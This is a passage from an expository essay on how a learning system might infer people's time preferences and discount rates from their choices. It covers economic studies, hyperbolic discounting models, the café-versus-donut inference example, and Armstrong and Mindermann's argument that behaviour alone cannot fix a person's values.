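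In an example that doesn't use the programme's actual terms, ten yearly payments of $10,000, starting in a year, are worth about $77,000 now at a discount rate of 5%, $47,000 at 17% and $31,000 at 30%. Someone who takes a lump sum of $47,000 instead therefore either is quite impatient or has another reason to want the money now.

Warner and Pleeter's estimates of individual discount rates ranged from 0 to over 30%, and varied with education, age, race, sex, number of dependents, test scores and the size of the payment. So even a perfect estimate of the average rate would be badly wrong for many people whose values a learner might want to infer.

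### What these choices measure besides impatience

Doubt that a later payment will arrive can look like impatience, as in the solar panel example. If someone has an annual discount rate of 5% and believes there is a 10% chance each year that the promised payment will fall through, they choose as if their rate were about 17%.

Some experimenters try to reduce this problem by delaying both payments, so that neither has the certainty of cash in hand. For example, they might offer $500 in one month or $550 in thirteen. But if the risk grows with time, the later payment is still riskier, and the estimated rate is still too high.

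Debt and credit have a similar effect. Someone who owes money at 25% interest should turn down the $550, however patient they are, because paying off $500 of the debt today saves them from owing $625 in a year. Even a very impatient person should take the $550 if they can borrow at 5%, because they can borrow about $524 against it today. In both cases, the choice reflects an interest rate, so an observer can infer little from it about how the person weighs their own future.

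This may be part of what Kai Ruggeri and colleagues (2022) observed when they tested 13,629 people in 61 countries. Lower-income groups' choices did not differ significantly from those of other groups, but populations' choices were clearly correlated with economic inequality and broader financial circumstances. If circumstances cause some of this impatience, a discount factor estimated from people who are short of money may not describe them once they are financially secure.

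Estimates of a person's discount rate also depend on how much they value extra money. Suppose someone is indifferent between $100 now and $130 in a year. Their annual discount rate is 30% if the value of money rises in proportion to the amount, but about 14% if it rises with the square root of the amount, because $130 is then worth only 14% more to them than $100. Some experimenters correct for this by also asking people to choose between lotteries, which shows how quickly the value of extra money falls off.

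All of these problems arise partly because money is only a stand-in for consumption. People can save a payment or borrow against it, so receiving money today doesn't mean enjoying it today. Cheung, Tymula and Wang, in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, compared money with other rewards using a model that multiplies every delayed reward by a number β, on top of ordinary exponential discounting. A β of 1 means no special preference for the present. After correcting for selective reporting, they estimated β at 0.938 for money and 0.750 for other rewards. Any delay therefore reduced the weight of those other rewards by a quarter, in addition to the exponential discounting.

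This extra drop can make the same person look very impatient or fairly patient, depending on the delay. Suppose someone has a β of 0.75 and otherwise discounts at 5% a year. A learner that assumes exponential discounting and observes only choices between now and next month would infer an annual rate of over 3,000%. It would infer 8% if it observed only choices between now and ten years from now.

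People also seem to discount different things at different rates. Matousek and colleagues found that people were less patient about health than about money. If so, no single discount factor can be right for both. If someone discounts money at 20% and health at 40%, a learner that assumes 20% for both will correctly infer how much they value their future wealth but underestimate how much they value their health in ten years by a factor of 4.7.

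### Inferring what people want when they give in to temptation

A learner can try to infer the discount rate along with the reward, instead of taking the rate from surveys. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmueller and Goodman did this for simulated people walking to lunch, who might discount hyperbolically or have false beliefs about which restaurants were open. Their learner calculated how probable many combinations of tastes, beliefs, impatience and noise were, given the person's route.

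In one example, Alice sets off by the shortest path to a vegetarian café but goes into a donut shop on the way. Another branch of the shop was closer to where she started. If donuts were all she wanted, she should have gone to the closer branch, and if she preferred the café, she should have kept walking. Exponential discounting can explain her route only as a mistake. A naive hyperbolic discounter, who doesn't foresee that her preference will change, could easily take it.

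Her route also puts limits on how much she likes the café. Suppose k is 1, a donut is worth 10, the closer branch is 10 steps away, the branch she passes is 11 steps away and the café is 13. She sets off for the café only if it is worth more than 12.7, since its value divided by 14 must exceed 10/11. When she is one step from the donut shop, the café is three steps away, and she gives in only if it is worth less than 20. So the café is worth between 12.7 and 20 to her, which is more than a donut but less than twice as much.

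The learner can also conclude that someone prefers an option they choose less often. After seeing a person choose donuts on two outings and the café on one, it assigned a 59% probability to the person preferring the café. On the café outing, the person took a long detour around a donut shop, which suggested that they were trying to avoid temptation. A learner that didn't model time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts and treated the café outing as noise.

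Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with human judgements. When 50 people saw the same three outings, 54% thought the person preferred the café. The reported margin of error is 7 percentage points, so the result is compatible with an even split. If each of the 50 people gave one answer, the margin would be closer to 14 points.

The explanations people gave are more informative. In another experiment, 120 people saw evidence that the walker liked the café, then rated several explanations of a new route. They rated giving in to temptation or avoiding it highest. But when 71 other people explained the routes without that evidence, they more often suggested that the walker had a false belief, such as not knowing about the closer branch, or preferred one shop to another. The learner also ranked these explanations above time inconsistency.

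The agreement suggests that the learner reasons somewhat as people do about temptation, but people could be wrong about what Alice wants. Evans and colleagues call for alternatives to human judgement as a standard. Their definition of a preference also matters because it compares the café and the donuts by their value before any discounting, and so treats Alice's impatience only as an obstacle to what she wants, never as part of it.

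### Whether impatience is a value or an error

One could object that Alice wanted a donut. On this view, how much someone cares about next year is as much part of their values as how much they care about food, and an adviser is no more entitled to correct one than the other.

The argument is strongest for someone who discounts at a steady exponential rate, because they never abandon a plan merely because time has passed and may never regret being impatient. If their rate is 30% a year, an adviser that insisted on 5% would have them give up 100 now for 170 in ten years. That 170 is worth only about 12 to them today, so they could reasonably doubt that the adviser was serving their interests.

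The opposing view starts from cases where people reject their own impatience. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day but regrets it and wishes to quit. A learner that inferred that this person values smoking above health might predict their behaviour very well and still be wrong about what they value.

But this argument applies only to impatience that the person rejects. It doesn't justify correcting the steady discounter, unless one believes that caring less about one's own future is a mistake even for someone who has thought it over and is content with it.

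One compromise is to treat present bias as an error and keep the rest of the discounting. With a β of 0.75 and an annual rate of 5%, a reward a year away would count for 95% of an immediate one instead of 71%. Even this isn't always right, because someone who is hungry, or whose rent is due today, has a good reason to give the present special weight.

The dispute has large practical consequences. Suppose the person will give up at most 100 now for an outcome in ten years, and the learner is given their actual discount rate, 30%. It correctly infers that the outcome will be worth 1,379 when it arrives. If the impatience is part of the person's values, γ_E should equal γ_D, and an adviser should recommend giving up at most 100. If the impatience is an error and the right rate is 5%, the adviser should recommend giving up as much as 847.

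Both views require an accurate γ_D, since the learner can't infer the 1,379 without it. Correcting impatience also makes γ_E differ from γ_D, so the learner is no longer guaranteed to rank policies correctly.

### Why behaviour can't settle the dispute

Suppose the state includes the date, so rewards can depend on it. One person has the reward R and discounts it by γ at each step. Another does not discount, but their reward at step t is γᵗR. They make the same choices in every situation because both maximise the same sum. We can therefore describe any exponential discounter as planning impatiently or as valuing early rewards more, and their choices can't show which description is right.

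This is a special case of a much broader problem that Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They call the rule that turns a person's reward into behaviour a planner. It corresponds to the behavioural model in earlier sections, except that the learner doesn't know what it is. They prove that for any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce that policy.

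Observing the person in more environments doesn't necessarily help, since a planner can include a different mistake for each one. Whatever a machine does, its loss would be at least half of the greatest possible loss under some reward that fits the person's behaviour.

One would normally rule out such contrived explanations by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward, and argue that this doesn't solve the problem. Consider someone who pays into a pension every month. Three explanations are about as simple as any could be:

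- The person wants nothing, and their planner just produces the behaviour we see.
- They get a reward of 1 for whatever they actually do and 0 for anything else, and always choose the action with the highest immediate reward.
- They get a reward of −1 for whatever they do and 0 for anything else, and always choose the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Any explanation that fits contains enough information to work out the behaviour, so it can't be much simpler than the behaviour. Each of these three explanations adds only a few lines of code to a description of the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward in any explanation gives another explanation that is about as simple but has the opposite values. Counting the program's running time as well as its length doesn't rule out the contrived explanations either.

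The explanation with a reward of 1 is especially relevant to discounting because it describes someone with a discount factor of zero, who enjoys paying into a pension and doesn't care at all about retirement. Paying in is perfectly rational for such a person, so there is no impatience to correct. A learner with a general preference for simplicity could therefore conclude that a careful saver is completely short-sighted.

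Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, based on informal arguments, that any explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than these. It would have to specify how strong each bias is in each situation, and people disagree about what counts as a bias. Simplicity depends on the programming language, and in some contrived language the right explanation is the shortest. Their results apply to languages that can express a few basic operations briefly, such as reversing a sign or finding the largest number in a list.

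A learner can avoid the strangest explanations by considering only planners that discount exponentially and make occasional random mistakes. This rules out the explanation that a person is trying to minimise their reward. But the learner still can't tell impatient planning from a reward that itself shrinks over time, because both involve an allowed planner. A preference for simplicity hardly helps, since the two descriptions differ mainly in where the factor γᵗ appears.

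### What other assumptions and evidence would have to show

Armstrong and Mindermann think it may still be possible to infer values. People routinely judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgements often agree, so they must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observing behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and hope that a few of them, together with enough data, would be sufficient.

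For the discount factor, such an assumption would have to specify which kinds of impatience count as errors. One candidate is that when someone abandons a plan at the last moment, the plan is the better guide to what they want. Under this assumption, Alice wanted the café. But it doesn't settle whether someone who discounts steadily at 30% and always sticks to their plans is making an error. People might also disagree about the assumption itself. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that judgements of rationality vary between cultures, and that people's assessments of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

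We could also look at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, also called Alice, who calls a bet from Bob. She may want to win his money, or she may want to flatter him by losing. The two rewards are exact opposites in this hand, but either could lead her to call. If we could see that she estimated her chances from the cards and called because she expected to win, we would conclude that she wanted the money. If she judged Bob's confidence and called because she expected to lose, we would conclude that she wanted to please him.

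To use this approach for time preference, researchers would need to find something in the brain that represents how good a future outcome will be when it arrives, and show that the person discounts this value only later, while planning. They would also have to be sure they had interpreted these signals correctly, which Armstrong and Mindermann recognise as a serious difficulty. Even then, they would have shown only where the discounting happens, and the person might still endorse it.

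Observing a different kind of behaviour can also help with some errors. In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021), the learner watches people make separate yes-or-no decisions with incomplete information, such as a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient who may be ill, and infers how they weigh one kind of mistake against another. The paper shows that these preferences are easier to identify when the decisions are more uncertain, and that the learner can identify them exactly even if the person doesn't decide optimally.

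But these decisions don't form a sequence, so the method doesn't estimate γ. If treatment causes harm now and a missed diagnosis causes harm in ten years, we can infer only the discounted weight of the later harm from the doctor's choices. To separate the size of that harm from the discounting, we would again need decisions with different delays.

The most direct way to learn how people want to weigh the future is to ask them. In *Social Time Preferences for Health and Money Elicited with a Choice Experiment*, 173 health-care professionals and 34 health policymakers chose between immediate and delayed benefits to society. For health benefits, the median annual discount rate was 2.7% for a 5-year delay, 1.3% for 10 years and 1.1% for 40 years. For money, it was 6.6% for 5 years and 4.8% for 10.

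These rates are far below most rates from experiments on people's own choices. The respondents were also more patient about health than about money, whereas Matousek and colleagues found the opposite for individuals. The comparison is rough because the samples and methods differ, but it suggests that discount rates depend heavily on whether people are answering for society or for themselves. The mean rate for health benefits after 5 years was 10.7%, about four times the median, so some respondents gave rates far above the median.

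A stated rate is evidence about an individual's values only if it concerns that person's own future, stays roughly the same when the wording changes, and excludes doubts about whether the benefit will arrive. Even a rate that met these conditions might not describe how the person behaves. Someone might act as if their rate were 30% but sincerely say they would like it to be 5%. An adviser could reasonably use the 5% rate to set γ_E, which determines what it recommends. If the learner also used that rate to set γ_L, which it uses to interpret the person's past choices, it would understate the value of their ten-year goals by a factor of 8.5.
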